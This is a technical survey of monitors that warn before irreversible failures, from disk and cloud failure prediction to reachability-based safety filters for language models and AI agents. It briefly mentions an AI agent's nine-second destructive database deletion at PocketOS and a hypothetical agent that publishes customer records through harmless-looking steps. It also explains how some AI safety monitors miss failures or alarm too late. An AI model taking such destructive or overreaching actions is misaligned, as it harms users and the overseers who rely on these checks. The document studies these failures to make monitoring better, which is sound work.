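# Early-warning monitors for irreversible failure in software systems and AI agents

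## What an early-warning monitor is and when a warning is useful

An early-warning monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm while there is still time to prevent a failure. The system may be a single disk, an operating system, a cloud service, or an AI agent, a language model that acts by running commands and calling other software. Most research on such monitors comes from reliability engineering, where the usual aim is to restart or repair a component before its users notice anything. Some failures cannot be undone, such as the loss of the only copy of a database or the public release of a confidential message, so a monitor for them is useful only if it warns before they happen.

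### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms that later work on failure prediction relies on. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, a bug that stops a program from releasing memory is a fault, which is dormant until that code runs. The unneeded memory that the program then holds is the error. The failure occurs when no memory remains and the program stops responding.

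Many errors never lead to a failure. In *Measuring lead times for failure prediction*, Cerveira, Domingos and colleagues (2021) flipped single bits in a processor's registers 1,705 times while it was running a hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. Only 689 of those faults (40.4%) led to a failure.

Detecting a failure means establishing that it has happened, for instance because a server no longer answers. Predicting a failure means inferring from the system's present state that one will probably follow. A prediction relies on either an error the system has already reported or a side effect of a fault, such as shrinking free memory caused by a memory leak. *Proactive Fault Management* (Salfner, 2010) calls such a side effect a symptom. Errors can die out without causing a failure, so a monitor can identify an error correctly and still predict a failure that never happens.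 Failure prediction covers one running system over the next seconds, minutes or hours. Long-run estimates of a product's quality belong to reliability modelling, which *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?* (Feldt, 2013) suggests could be called offline failure prediction.

### What makes a failure irreversible

A failure is irreversible if no available action restores what was lost within an acceptable time and cost. Because this depends on which recovery options are available, the same command can be harmless on one machine and ruinous on another. Deleting a file is irreversible if there is no backup. If last night's backup exists, the deletion is a nuisance, though today's changes to the file are still lost. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by how far someone can reverse them. It treats reversibility as a "declared recovery contract", meaning that the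 class depends on backups and recovery commands that the people running the system must supply. If the backup turns out to be empty, the label "reversible" was wrong from the start, and inspecting the command would not have shown the error.

Restoring a backup cannot undo a sent email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which software can undo only in part. Some of those changes can be compensated for, as when the sender of an email sends a correction or the buyer of a ticket cancels it for a fee. The paper counts an action as irreversible if no such compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive, so the classification depends partly on what cost the people affected are willing to accept. Compensation can also leave the harm in place. *Can You Undo It?*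 points out that people who read a public message may remember it after its author deletes it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical programs, describes a similar limit on undo buttons, which restore a program's local memory but don't reverse effects in other applications. Its examples of irreversible actions are deleting account archives and completing financial settlements.

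Every irreversible failure has a point of no return, after which no available action can prevent the failure. A system can pass this point while users still see normal service, so an alarm raised before the failure may still come too late.

### The four parts of a monitor

Every monitor that leads to action has four parts: signals, an estimate of risk, a threshold and a response. For example, *Predicting Failures in Multi-Tier Distributed Systems* (Mariani, Pezzè and colleagues, 2019) describes PreMiSE, a monitor built for an internet telephone service in a small private cloud.

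The signals were 633 measurements, sampled every 60 seconds from 14 physical and virtual machines. They included processor use and the number of rejected calls.

PreMiSE estimated risk in two stages. The researchers trained a baseline model on two weeks of normal operation to learn the expected range of each measurement and how the measurements usually relate to each other. For example, heavy processor load is normal when many calls are coming in but suspicious when few are. A second model, trained on runs with deliberately inserted faults, then checked whether the anomalies of the past 90 minutes resembled those that precede a known type of failure. *Advanced Failure Prediction in Complex Software Systems* (Hoffmann, Salfner and Malek, 2004) instead estimated the probability of failure over time from a telecommunication platform's error log, using a Markov chain, a model in which the probability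 of the next state depends only on the present state. In this type of model, an irreversible failure is an absorbing state, which the system never leaves after entering it.

The monitor raises an alarm when its estimate crosses a threshold. PreMiSE gave a general alert first, and named a specific type of failure only after predicting that type four times in a row with at least 90% confidence. Waiting for repeated predictions filters out flukes but leaves less time to act.

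The response is whatever follows the alarm. Salfner divides responses into those that avoid downtime, such as lowering the load or switching to a standby component early, and those that shorten it, such as preparing a repair in advance. Faster repair doesn't help when repair is impossible, but taking a backup in time can make an otherwise irreversible failure reversible. Otherwise the response has to bring the system to a safe state, where it can remain without causing the harm in question. Some designs automate this step through runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor switches control from an untrusted component to a simpler trusted one. PreMiSE left the response to operators or to separate self-healing software.

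### Measuring the quality of warnings

Three ratios describe how often a monitor is right. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of failures that the monitor warned of. Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by a failure. The false alarm rate is the share of failure-free runs or periods in which the monitor raised an alarm. Suppose a monitor runs for 1,000 days, 10 of which end in a failure. It raises an alarm on 9 of those 10 days and on 50 of the 990 days without a failure. Its recall is 9/10, or 90%, and its false alarm rate is 50/990, about 5%. Its precision is only 9/59, about 15%, because failure-free days outnumber failure days 99 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces most of the alarms.

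Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, hides this problem. In Hoffmann and colleagues' data, 96 of 1,080 observations indicated a failure. A program that always predicted "no failure" would be right in 984 cases, or 91% (the published figure is "roughly 89%"), without ever giving a warning.

Recall alone is just as misleading. Mariani and colleagues ran a commercial IBM anomaly detector on the same telephone service. When they counted every anomaly as a warning, its recall and false alarm rate were both 100%. When they counted only the persistent anomalies that trigger the tool's alarms, its recall fell to zero. PreMiSE had 98.8% precision and recall, but 624 of the 648 test runs contained an inserted fault. In ordinary operation, where faults are rare, the same false alarm rate would mean lower precision.

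The horizon is how far ahead a monitor has to predict, and the lead time is the time, or number of steps, between the first alarm and the failure. Researchers do not use "lead time" consistently. *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (Dória and Campos, 2026) uses it in one place for a setting, the minimum notice that a prediction must give. A prediction made at time *t* then covers the interval from *t* + Δ*l* to *t* + Δ*l* + Δ*p*, where Δ*l* is the minimum notice and Δ*p* is the length of the prediction window. Dória and Campos set both to five seconds, so the monitor had to predict failures between five and ten seconds ahead. Operators need to know the actual notice, which was much longer in this study, with a median of 82.5 seconds on the workload that was also used for training.

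Hoffmann and colleagues observe that a longer prediction window makes the task easier but the result less meaningful. For example, a forecast that a server will fail within the next ten years is probably correct, but it does not help the operator decide when to act.

### The condition for a useful warning

A warning is useful only if

lead time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act.

A disk with 40 GB free that fills at 5 GB an hour will be full in eight hours. It stores readings from an experiment that nobody can repeat, so any reading that arrives after the disk is full is lost for good. An operator needs one hour to notice an alarm and choose a response, then three hours to move data elsewhere, and the space becomes free only at the end. The disk takes in another 20 GB during those four hours, so the last useful alarm comes at 20 GB free.

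The point of no return is lower, at 15 GB, because moving the data takes three hours. An alarm at 18 GB would come before that point and more than three and a half hours before the failure, so an ordinary recall calculation would count it as a success. But the operator would only start the move at 13 GB, which is too late to save the data.

The 20 GB threshold also depends on how fast the disk fills. If the rate doubles to 10 GB an hour, 20 GB of free space lasts only two hours, and the alarm would have to come at 40 GB. A monitor can adjust to such a change by dividing free space by the current rate and raising an alarm when four hours remain. If software starts the move automatically as soon as the alarm sounds, the response takes less time and the threshold can drop from 20 GB to 15 GB. Operators then get fewer alarms about disks that would have stopped filling anyway.

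Some evaluations build this condition into the scoring. *Analysis of key flavors of event-driven predictive maintenance* (2021) gives no credit for a prediction made when less time remains before the equipment fails than the repair takes. Predictions that come too early count as unnecessary, because a technician who acts on them replaces a part that still has useful life left.

Cerveira and colleagues argue that engineers should measure the available lead time before they build any predictor. They define lead time as the interval from the fault to the failure, which is the longest warning a perfect monitor could give. In their experiments, it averaged 594 milliseconds for hardware faults and 54 seconds for software faults. The software intervals ranged from 25 milliseconds to nearly 14 minutes, and 84% of those failures came within 40 seconds. The sub-second figures are rough because the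 tests for failure ran only about once a second. Even so, no person could respond to the hardware faults in time, and few could respond to most of the software faults. Mariani and colleagues obtained at least 48 minutes between alarm and failure with the faults they studied, which leaves time for a person to step in.

### Four ways of approaching failure

How much warning is possible depends heavily on how a system fails. Dória and Campos used a public dataset of Linux runs with deliberately inserted faults and calculated how long before each failure the measurements first became clearly abnormal. The median was 215 seconds for processor-related failures, 97 seconds for crashes, 41 seconds for memory failures and 38 seconds for hangs. Each median is based on between 3 and 16 runs. The method also set its threshold at 35% of the peak disturbance in each run, which is known only after the run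 ends, so a live monitor may not match these times. The researchers conclude that early warning is a property of the failure mechanism, not the detection algorithm. The differences between mechanisms are large enough to take seriously, but the comparison used only one measure of onset, so it cannot rule out that a different algorithm would detect some of these failures sooner.

Gradual wear is the most favourable case for early warning. A resource runs down or a component deteriorates, as with the filling disk or a memory leak. Programs that run for a long time tend to fail more often, which engineers call software aging, and Feldt lists memory use and response times as the typical measurements for tracking it. The monitor follows the trend and estimates when it will reach the limit. Warnings can come hours ahead, as they do for some graphics processor (GPU) failures.

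Loss of stability is harder to see because average load or response time may look normal while it happens. A stable system returns to its normal state after a small disturbance. As conditions worsen, it can recover more slowly, which is known as critical slowing down, until a disturbance that was once harmless tips it into a different state. The warning signs are larger fluctuations and readings that each resemble the previous one more closely. A large enough shock can tip the system before either sign appears. In software, the result may be a metastable failure, which starts with a temporary trigger and sustains itself after the trigger is gone. For example, a burst of traffic slows a server, its clients resend their unanswered requests, and these keep the server overloaded after the burst ends. Warnings of overload tend to be short. *Cloud Failure Prediction with Hierarchical Temporal Memory*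 (2021) describes a method that predicted failures 4 to 159 minutes ahead, with a median of 54 minutes. Warnings were shortest for failures from excessive workload because the monitor usually recognised them only once the system was already congested.

A chain of individually harmless steps leaves no trend in memory use or response time. An AI agent might copy customer records into a working folder as a routine step in preparing a report, then later make the folder public so that a colleague can open a chart. Each action is permissible on its own, but together they publish the records. A monitor that checks one action at a time would pass both. The signal is in the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the observations that followed. The trace helps only if the monitor can recognise which combinations of actions are dangerous. Steps are a natural unit for lead time here,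 because an agent may take its next action in a second or wait an hour for a person to reply.

A single sudden action gives a monitor no earlier decline to detect. The system is healthy until a person or program issues a deletion, a payment or a message. At the software company PocketOS, an AI agent's destructive deletion took nine seconds, far too little time for an operator to notice an alarm and intervene. Crashes can be equally abrupt. Mariani and colleagues do not expect PreMiSE to predict some crashes of physical and virtual machines, because these can occur without any visible decline in the measurements. Unlike a crash, an instruction exists as text before it takes effect, so a monitor can check it before it runs. The signals are the proposed command, its target and the state of the backups, and the lead time is however long the system holds the command before running it.

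## Working out where failure becomes unavoidable

### Two boundaries

A system on its way to an irreversible failure crosses two boundaries. After the first, it will fail unless someone intervenes. After the second, the point of no return, no intervention can save it. A warning is useful between the two. Before the first boundary, the system would stay safe without help, and after the second, an alarm can only help people limit the damage.

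Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) down a dead-end street towards a wall, with cruise control holding its speed. If nobody brakes, it will hit the wall from anywhere in the street, so the first boundary is the entrance to the street, 200 m from the wall. The brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m.

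The point of no return is therefore 25 m from the wall. If braking starts half a second after the alarm, the car covers 10 m first, so the last useful warning comes at 35 m.

The first boundary depends on what the system does when left alone. If an attentive driver always starts braking hard 60 m from the wall, the car never crosses the first boundary, and an alarm at the entrance to the street is a false alarm. The second boundary depends on which interventions are available. With worn brakes that slow the car at only 5 m/s², this point of no return moves out to 40 m from the wall.

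### Reachability analysis and the value function

Control engineers locate the point of no return with reachability analysis, which works backwards from failure. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the most general version of the method, uses the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The analysis finds every earlier state from which the aircraft could come closer than that, even with the best possible control.

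The calculation starts from a margin function *l*(*x*), which measures how far a state *x* is from failure and is zero or negative in failure. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall. The value *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin the system will reach from *x* onwards if it follows the best available recovery policy, a policy being a rule for choosing actions:

*V*(*x*) = max over policies of [ min over future times of *l* ].

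If *V*(*x*) is positive, at least one policy keeps the system out of failure. If it is zero or negative, no policy does, and the system has reached the point of no return. For a car driving toward a wall at distance *d* and speed *v*, the formula is *V* = *d* − *v*²/16. At 30 m and 20 m/s, *V* is 5 m, because a perfect emergency stop would end 5 m from the wall. At 20 m and the same speed, *V* is −5 m, because the car would need another 5 m to stop.

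If we replace the best recovery policy with the system's own behaviour, we get a different function, *V*own, which we can use to find the first boundary. The table shows the smallest margin for the car at 20 m/s under three policies.

| Distance to the wall | Brakes hard at once | Brakes hard after 0.5 s | Cruise control holds the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 75 m | 65 m | collision |
| 30 m | 5 m | −5 m | collision |
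| 20 m | −5 m | −15 m | collision |

The system's own behaviour can never do better than the best policy, so *V*own is never larger than *V*. A warning could prevent a failure in exactly the states where *V*own ≤ 0 < *V*. A monitor that computes only *V*own can find the start of this zone but not its end. The middle column is the one that matters to the alarm's designer, because it describes the response that will actually happen, including its delay.

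Real systems also face disturbances, such as wind or ice. Bansal and colleagues model the disturbance as an opponent in a game who knows the controller's choice at each moment and picks the worst reply. If ice might halve the car's braking to 4 m/s², this analysis puts the point of no return at 50 m. A car on a dry road could still stop from 30 m, so the analysis classes some states as unrecoverable when they are recoverable in practice. But any state it classes as safe stays safe under every disturbance within the assumed limits.

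The tutorial also distinguishes a backward reachable set, which contains the states that lead to failure at exactly the end of the horizon, from a backward reachable tube, which contains the states that lead to failure at any moment within it. Engineers need the tube for irreversible failures, because a failure partway through the horizon also counts.

In a system that moves in steps, *V* obeys a simple recursion, the Bellman equation, which *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives as

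*V*(*x*) = min{ *l*(*x*), max over actions of *V*(next state) }.

Take a scheduled deletion of a database that has no backup. An operator can cancel the deletion while it is waiting in the queue but not once it is running. Let the margin be 1 while the data exist and −1 once they are gone. The calculation works backwards:

- Data gone: *V* = −1.
- Deletion running: every action leads to "data gone", so *V* = min{1, −1} = −1.
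- Deletion queued: cancelling leads back to normal operation, where *V* = 1, so *V* = min{1, 1} = 1.

With no operator present, the queued deletion will start by itself, so *V*own for that state is −1. The warning zone is therefore the time the deletion spends in the queue. While the deletion starts up, the data are still intact, but *V* is already negative.

### The cost of computing the value

For the database, the recursion covers four states. For a continuous system, engineers usually lay a grid over all possible states and compute *V* at every grid point. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. This exponential growth still limits the classical method to systems with few variables, according to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026). Engineers can split some systems into smaller parts and solve each one separately. Bansal and colleagues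 describe exact results of this kind for six- and ten-variable models of a small four-rotor drone. A language model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers, which is far too many for any grid.

The alternative is to train a neural network to approximate *V*. DeepReach, one such tool, learns *V* from the equations of motion. Its output may be wrong in places. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) covers methods for checking a learned tube afterwards and recovering a region that is safe with a stated probability. Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of many trial runs. When nobody can write down the equations of motion, researchers train a second network, called a world model, to predict what each action will do, and then train *V* on those predictions.

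A mistake in the world model then becomes a mistake in *V*. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. An existing safety filter, LatentSafe, took control whenever the learned *V* fell below a threshold. In the run they illustrate, LatentSafe's world model was slightly wrong, and the filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. In another simulation, a car entered a slippery area that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. One filter used disagreement among several networks to detect unfamiliar situations, but the networks agreed and were all wrong, and the car hit an obstacle.

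Cao and Bansal's remedy compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. When recent errors are large, the filter searches a wider range of states around the predicted one and acts on the lowest *V* it finds. They also tested it on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best older filter. The remedy can react only after a prediction has been wrong, and it has no formal guarantee of safety.

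### Verdicts from every possible continuation

Software engineers also use logic to work out when failure becomes unavoidable. In runtime verification, a monitor compares a program's trace with a formal rule, often written in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". These rules describe runs that go on forever, but a monitor can check only the part of a run that has happened so far.

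Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart gave the monitor three possible verdicts (true, false and inconclusive), an approach that *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) calls anticipatory. The monitor returns false as soon as every possible continuation of the trace would violate the rule. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls a trace that has reached this point a bad prefix. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) attributes two principles to Bauer and his colleagues. Impartiality means that the monitor gives no final verdict while both outcomes are possible, and anticipation means that it gives one as soon as only one outcome remains.

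For example, a rule might require an AI agent to restore a database at some point and never to touch it after handing over control. If the agent hands over control without having restored the database, no forbidden action has occurred yet, but a violation is already unavoidable because the agent must either leave the database unrestored or touch it after the handover. An anticipatory monitor reports the violation at the handover.

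A false verdict never changes, since every continuation of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix. In this report's terms, it is an absorbing state. The run has already passed the point of no return, so the alarm comes too late to keep the rule. The real system may have passed its own point of no return even earlier, because a false verdict requires every possible continuation to break the rule, including sequences of events that the system could never produce.

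Predictive runtime verification uses a model of the system to exclude sequences of events that the system cannot produce. In *Predictive Varanus* (2026), the monitor reports a violation when every continuation the model allows would break the rule. For example, suppose the rule is "never delete the database" and a clean-up script always deletes the database a minute after it starts. A monitor with a model of the script can raise the alarm when the script starts. Without the model, it has to wait for the deletion, because the events observed so far don't rule out the script stopping first.

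Whether that alarm leaves time to act depends on what the model includes. If the model describes the script running unattended, a verdict of false means that the run has crossed the first boundary, and an operator still has a minute to stop it. If the model also includes the operator's option to stop the script, the verdict stays inconclusive until stopping it can no longer prevent the failure. The first model therefore suits an engineer who wants an early warning, and the second suits one who wants to find the point of no return.

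Even with anticipation, no finite trace can settle a rule such as "the drone arrives at its destination and leaves it infinitely often", an example from *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019). Exact verdicts can also take a lot of computation. According to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), they require solving a PSPACE-complete problem, and no fast general method is known for such problems. The paper describes an evaluation that needs less computation. It works through the parts of a rule one at a time but cannot recognise when they contradict each other. In the handover example it would keep returning "inconclusive", because each half of the rule can still be satisfied on its own.

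Predictive monitors also need a model of the system, which often does not exist. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes that language models could suggest likely continuations, with the monitor falling back on ordinary verification when the suggestions prove unreliable, but reports no experiments. A verdict based on likely continuations would lack the certainty that distinguishes predictive monitoring from statistical forecasting.

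### When a partly visible system allows a certain warning

Monitors can rarely observe everything that happens in a system. Genc and Lafortune worked out when a monitor with a correct model but a partial view can predict a failure with certainty, a property they called predictability. It is stricter than diagnosability, which only requires the monitor to detect a fault within a limited number of steps after it happens, too late to prevent an irreversible failure.

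Cassez and Grastien (2013), in *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems*, give a condition equivalent to the original one. Let *O*(*w*) be the part of a run *w* that the monitor can observe. A failure *f* is predictable if no two failure-free runs *w* and *u* exist such that

- *f* can happen immediately after *w*,
- *u* can continue forever without *f*, and
- *O*(*w*) = *O*(*u*).

If two such runs existed, a monitor that raised an alarm after seeing *O*(*w*) would sometimes interrupt the harmless run *u*, and one that stayed silent would sometimes miss the failure. Raising the alarm earlier would not help, because the two runs also look the same at every earlier point.

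A small automaton from Genc and Lafortune's work, which Cassez and Grastien reproduce, meets the condition. Here its events stand for the steps of a clean-up job. The automaton can produce two kinds of run:

- Dry run: *d*, *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*, …
- Real run: *a*, *c*, *f*, …

A job has two possible runs. In the first, an operator switches the job to a test mode (*d*), the job starts (*a*), and it then writes log lines indefinitely (*b*). In the second, the job starts (*a*), locks the database (*c*) and deletes it (*f*). The monitor observes *a*, *b* and *c* but not *d*. Both runs look the same to the monitor after *a*, but once it observes *c* it can predict the deletion with certainty, because the job never locks the database in test mode.

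If the monitor cannot observe locks either, then just before the deletion it has observed only *a*, which is also what it observes when a dry run has just started. No algorithm can predict the deletion with certainty from that record. Recording the locks would fix this. Without them, a monitor can still estimate how likely the deletion is, for example with a Markov chain, but it will miss some failures or raise some false alarms.

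Predictability alone does not guarantee enough notice. In the first version of the example, the deletion is the next event after the alarm. Cassez and Grastien therefore define a stronger property, which requires the prediction to come at least a given time before the failure. When they add clocks to the example, a run with no *b* in the first two time units must be the dangerous one, so the monitor can raise the alarm at least three time units before the deletion. An engineer can check predictability quickly for a system without clocks, but with clocks the problem is PSPACE-complete.

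### Latent reachability in language models

Many safety filters for language models check each word or action as the model produces it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that such filters do not look ahead and may detect a harmful outcome only once the system can no longer avoid it.

Karnik and Bansal (2025) tried to add that lookahead in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their system, BRT-Align, uses the list of numbers that the model's 20th layer computes for the latest token as its state. They assumed that the model always picks the most likely next token, so that each state leads to exactly one continuation.

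The margin is 0.5 − *c*, where *c* is the probability that the text so far is offensive, as estimated by a separate program trained on about 58 million tweets. Failure therefore means text that this program rates as at least 50% likely to be offensive. Karnik and Bansal define *V* assuming the best possible intervention, but their monitor estimates *V*own, the lowest margin the response will reach if nobody interferes.

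The researchers trained a small neural network to predict this value from the model's internal state. One version, RL-BRT-Align, uses the Bellman equation to pass the lowest margin back from later tokens to earlier ones. A simpler version, Sample-BRT-Align, learns only the margin at the end of the response. They trained both versions on responses from five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful content. They compared both versions with two earlier methods. SAP draws a geometric boundary around safe responses in the model's internal space, and RE-Control learns to estimate how safe the finished response will be.

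The results for one of the models, Llama2-7b, were as follows.

| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 100% | 99.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 0% |
| RL-BRT-Align | 98.5% | 25.0% |
| Sample-BRT-Align | 96.0% | 16.1% |

SAP flagged nearly every response, and RE-Control flagged almost none. Badly placed thresholds may explain this, so the results do not prove that the signals behind these two older methods are useless. BRT-Align, however, clearly separates the two kinds of response.

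RL-BRT-Align warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average, which is too late for a person to respond but early enough for software to stop the model before the offensive words appear. The simpler version usually warned later. On gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the five models, it first flagged an offensive response after about 29 tokens, compared with 12 for RL-BRT-Align.

### Is a flagged response inevitable?

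Karnik and Bansal write that a harmful completion is "inevitable" when the estimated value is zero or negative. Their results show that this claim is too strong, for two reasons.

First, the monitor estimates *V*own, which assumes that nobody intervenes, so a flagged response has at most crossed the first boundary. BRT-Align can itself intervene. When the value falls below a threshold, it tries random small changes to the model's internal state and applies the one with the highest predicted value. On prompts that had led to offensive responses, RL-BRT-Align turned 85% of the responses inoffensive for Qwen2-1.5B, 73% for Llama2-7b, 69% for Ministral-8B, 67% for gpt-oss-20b and 54% for Falcon-7B, so most of the failures were still avoidable. The same tweet-trained program supplied the training signal and judged the results, so human readers might judge fewer of the responses inoffensive. Software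 can also stop the model before anyone sees the text, and when it can, almost no unfinished response is past the point of no return.

The second reason is that the value is a learned estimate. A quarter of Llama2-7b's harmless responses triggered an alarm, and these would have stayed harmless without intervention. On the BeaverTails test prompts, 14.1% of this model's responses were offensive, so 1,000 prompts would produce 141 offensive responses and 859 harmless ones. If the recall and false alarm rate in the table hold there, the monitor would flag 139 of the offensive responses and 215 of the harmless ones. Only 139 of the 354 alarms, or 39%, would precede an offensive response. On UltraSafety, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, only about 4% of the responses were offensive, and the same calculation gives 14%.

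False alarms can do damage when each one triggers a change to the text. Without steering, 98.1% of gpt-oss-20b's responses across all the test prompts were inoffensive. Repairing 67% of the offensive responses without changing any others should have raised that figure to about 99.4%, but in a separate test on the full set of prompts, it rose only to 98.3%. Steering may have made some harmless responses offensive, though the second test used a single training run, so the result could be due to chance. Steering also made some responses less coherent, including one from Llama2-7b that asked readers to put themselves in the shoes of a snowstorm.

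The claim is further weakened by its assumption that the same internal state always leads to the same response. Many applications pick tokens partly at random to vary the text, so the same state can lead to an offensive response one time and a harmless one the next. *V*own then has no single value, and the monitor should estimate a probability.

The other assumption is in how the network learns. Karnik and Bansal made training stable by using a discounted Bellman equation, which mixes 1% of the present margin into the value at every step. A bad outcome therefore counts for less the further away it is. Suppose a response is perfectly inoffensive (margin 0.5) until a final token makes it certainly offensive (margin −0.5). The equation gives a negative value only for the last 68 tokens before the failure, or the last 18 if the final margin is −0.1. Even a perfectly trained network would class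 earlier states as safe, although the model is already certain to produce the offensive text.

### Guardrails that learn to recover

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, estimate *V* instead of *V*own. They note that refusing to act is sometimes the dangerous choice, as when an AI agent steering a car towards an obstacle stops giving commands. Their guardrail, ReGuard, therefore learns a monitor and a recovery policy together.

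ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that the researchers fine-tuned with reinforcement learning in a simulator. It reads the same text description of the situation as the agent. For each action the agent proposes, ReGuard estimates the smallest margin that would follow if the agent took that action and the recovery policy then took over. The margin measures real outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes its own action. Because ReGuard needs no access to the agent's internals, the same model can protect different agents.

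A point of no return can be easy to miss. In one of the experiments, a shopping agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget but could remove only five items before checkout. The cart held seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. An unprotected agent based on Llama-3.1-8B removed the items priced at $68.50, $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99, in that order, and checked out at $118.98.

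Failure became unavoidable at the third removal. After two removals, the run could still have finished with the $14.47 and $16.99 items, for a total of $31.46. The third removal took away the $14.47 item, leaving the cheapest pair at $50.99, which was 99 cents over budget, with two removals still to go. A monitor tracking the cart total would have recorded a drop at every step, including the one from $377.44 to $362.97 at the third removal. ReGuard kept the $16.99 and $23.95 items and finished within the budget, at $40.94.

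This test covered only eight carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training for the task, each succeeded with seven. The Llama models without a guardrail succeeded with four or five.

The driving experiment was larger and easier to check, because the researchers could compare ReGuard with a near-ideal guardrail that knew the car's exact position. When each recovery policy drove the whole way, ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%, compared with 85.2% and 13.2% for the near-ideal version. GPT-5 reached the goal in 39.5% of runs, but its reasoning was set to the minimum, so this does not show how well it would drive with more reasoning. A policy trained on another language model's assessments of individual actions reached the goal in 44.4% of runs.

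ReGuard's monitor was less impressive than its driving. Pandya and colleagues count "safe" as the positive result. The monitor correctly classified 99% of the actions after which ReGuard's recovery policy succeeded, but only 56% of those after which it failed, so it classified the other 44% as safe when the car could no longer recover. The researchers conclude that the monitor overestimates the recovery policy. This is the more harmful kind of error when failures are irreversible, and the monitor's overall prediction score of 0.99 does not reveal it.

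The team also tested how much the timing of the alarm matters. They retrained LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a separate recovery policy. One such policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but it hardly improved the agents' success rate as a backup to LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard recognised a crash one step ahead, when the car was often already past the point of no return. Even a good recovery policy is of little use if the alarm comes after the last state from which the policy can succeed, and the same is true of backup controllers in aircraft and robots.

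In a third experiment, ReGuard could only give advice, and another language model played the driver. The researchers put the correct steering direction in ReGuard's prompt, so its task was to persuade the driver. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% when ReGuard intervened against actions it judged unsafe. With a second driver, which followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The point of no return therefore depends partly on whether the recipient of a warning will act on it. ReGuard intervened in 62% of the steps with the first driver and 72% with the second, and a human driver might well stop listening to warnings that frequent.

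All three experiments took place in simulators, where a crash does no harm and the program can learn from thousands of them. Pandya and colleagues call this the main limitation, because many settings where AI agents work have no simulator that reliably shows the outcome of an action. ReGuard also learns only one definition of failure at a time, so a shop that changed its rules would have to retrain it.

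## Predicting breakdown from gradual wear and resource loss

Monitors for gradual wear use online failure prediction methods, which forecast failures from a running system's current state. A 2010 survey by Salfner, Lenk and Malek classifies these methods by which stage, from fault to failure, a monitor collects its evidence at.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Branch | What the monitor reads | Example |
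|---|---|---|
| Failure tracking | The record of past failures | A server has crashed about once a week for a year |
| Symptom monitoring | Measurements that a fault changes as a side effect | Free memory shrinks from hour to hour |
| Detected-error reporting | Errors that the system has noticed and logged | The same three disk errors appear before most crashes |
| Undetected-error auditing | Stored data, which the monitor checks for damage | A checksum no longer matches the data |

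Failure tracking needs no access to the system's internals, but it ignores the system's present condition, so it mostly gives long-run odds of failure rather than a warning. Auditing can find damage before it has a visible effect, but Salfner's lecture on the taxonomy lists no established prediction methods for auditing. Feldt describes testing as another source of evidence. The survey leaves testing out because developers rarely test software while it is in service.

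Methods that predict failure from error logs differ in the information they use. Lin and Siewiorek's Dispersion Frame Technique (1990) uses only timing, applying rules of thumb to the number of errors in successive intervals. Vilalta and Ma's event-set method (2002) ignores timing within the log and looks for combinations of error types that often precede a failure. Salfner and Malek used both the type and the timing of errors. They trained one statistical model on error sequences that ended in failure and another on sequences that did not. The monitor calculates which model better fits a new sequence.

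Symptom monitoring suits gradual wear best, because a leak changes memory use long before it causes an error message. Choosing what to measure is difficult because, according to Salfner, a single machine can have up to 4,200 variables and hundreds of types of fault, too many to test every combination. Memory and disk space are easy to forecast because each needs only one measurement and a known limit.

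### Extrapolating a trend

Researchers often analyse such a measurement in two steps, which *On Software Ageing Indicators in OpenStack* (2024) applies to a cloud operating system. The first step, the Mann-Kendall test, checks whether there is a trend at all. It compares every pair of readings, adds 1 if the later reading is higher and subtracts 1 if it is lower. The second step, Sen's slope, measures how steep the trend is by taking the median slope over all pairs:

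slope = median of (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) / (*j* − *i*), for all *i* < *j*.

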